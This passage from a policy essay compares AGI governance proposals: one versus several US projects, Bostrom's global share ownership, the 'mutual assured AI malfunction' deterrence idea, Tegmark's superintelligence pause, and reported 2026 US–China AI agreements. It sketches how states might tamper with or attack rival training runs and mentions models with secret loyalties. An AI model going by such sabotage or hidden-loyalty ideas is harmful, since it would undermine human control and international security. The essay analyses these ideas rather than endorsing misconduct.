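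In 2024, Forethought compared one Western AI project with several and guessed, very tentatively, that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power. Rival companies can check each other's models for secret loyalties, and they have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to powerful AI. A single project could adopt rules that have the same effects, but the government could later drop them, while companies have to compete to survive.

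Keeping several projects gives the government less control over the pace, since it would have to make them all pause together. The effect on security is unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more determined spies.

Competition among American AI companies protects foreigners less than it protects Americans, because the companies would all be subject to American law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models with a single order. A Brazilian customer can switch from one American company to another, but that doesn't help if the US government stops all of them from selling to Brazil.

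### Selling shares to the world

Nick Bostrom thinks foreigners should be able to own part of the companies that build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a world in which one or more companies build AGI and people everywhere can buy shares in them, as can foreign governments, including America's rivals. The US could still regulate the companies and block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell. Some data centers would be abroad to make expropriation harder.

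Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence. He compares the models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Global stock ownership is also extremely unequal, but Bostrom estimates that its score is slightly lower, at 0.90–0.92.

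This is a fair criticism of a national project, but the plan gives up political equality. Influence would go to people with money, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

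Wide ownership wouldn't guarantee wide control either. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares have one vote each and founders' shares have 1,000. If founders' shares were 1% of the total and all the rest were ordinary, that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. (Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrative.)

The plan also relies on the US government respecting property rights once it has the power to ignore them. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful investors in the companies would resist expropriation, and they might if the government still needed their support. But foreign shareholders would have little recourse against a government that nobody could resist. This plan, like MacAskill's, therefore works best before anyone has decisive power.

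### Threatening sabotage

Another approach is to prevent anyone from gaining such power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that if one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival might begin with spying and then secretly tamper with a training run. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centers or the power plants that supply them, and as a last resort bomb them.

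Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because data centers are easy to attack and hard to defend. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

Deterrence lets China stop the US from dominating it, which China couldn't do in MacAskill's coalition. The US could likewise stop China from dominating it. Countries too weak to sabotage anyone would have no such power, but they would benefit because neither country could rule the world.

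The US would give up its chance of winning and have to accept that its data centers were targets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably only slow AI down. If projects became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff much more dangerous. Training runs often fail for no obvious reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives hackers cover. But a country could also mistake a bug for an attack and retaliate.

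To reduce these risks, they recommend building data centers far from cities, letting rivals inspect them, and agreeing on joint off-switches. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it mainly as a way to gain time for agreements. It also gives both sides a reason to make those agreements, since a country that lets inspectors in is less likely to be attacked.

### Not building superintelligence yet

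Max Tegmark would rather that nobody built superintelligence until they could show that they could control it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he proposes that countries go ahead at full speed with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He expects it to provide most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and safer roads. Developers of AGI would first have to prove that it was safe, with numbers, as regulators already require for nuclear reactors. (He puts the limit for a meltdown at one in a million per year.)

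Tegmark thinks this could start without a treaty. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose power to a machine, so each has a selfish reason to impose such standards at home. They could then harmonize their rules and work on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting them. A Brazilian might be glad to be safe from superintelligence but still object that two countries had decided the matter for everyone.

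This plan delays the benefits that only superintelligence could bring, perhaps by a couple of decades. Some people would die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Tegmark thinks the wait is worth it, and he is right if the chance of losing control is anywhere near as high as he believes.

MacAskill thinks pausing now would backfire. He told 80,000 Hours that less careful developers would catch up with the leaders while everyone stockpiled chips, so if anyone broke the pause, AI would advance faster than before. He would prefer to slow down later, when AI begins to automate AI research. This is a reasonable objection to a pause on training alone, but limiting chips as well would partly address it.

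Tegmark's plan also postpones the question of who should have the power. His pause would end once somebody knew how to control superintelligence, which the case for American dominance already assumes. But the delay could be useful if governments spent it agreeing on how to share control.

### What the US and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk, though not about sharing control. Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

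Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and that it led China by at least a year, perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He was talking about China, but the same attitude would make it hard to persuade him to give eight allies a veto.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he saw no conflict between this agreement and competing for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

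Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview, and China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't settled what counts as a major operation or how much a human has to do.

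Even a vague promise could help if it made both militaries more cautious about handing decisions to machines, and a channel for communicating about incidents might keep an accident from becoming a war. But neither would limit how powerful American or Chinese AI can become, restrict how either country may use it against a third, or prevent control of it from concentrating in a few people. As Bessent described it, the agreement would allow a president to send an army of drones into another country, as long as the president gave the order in person.
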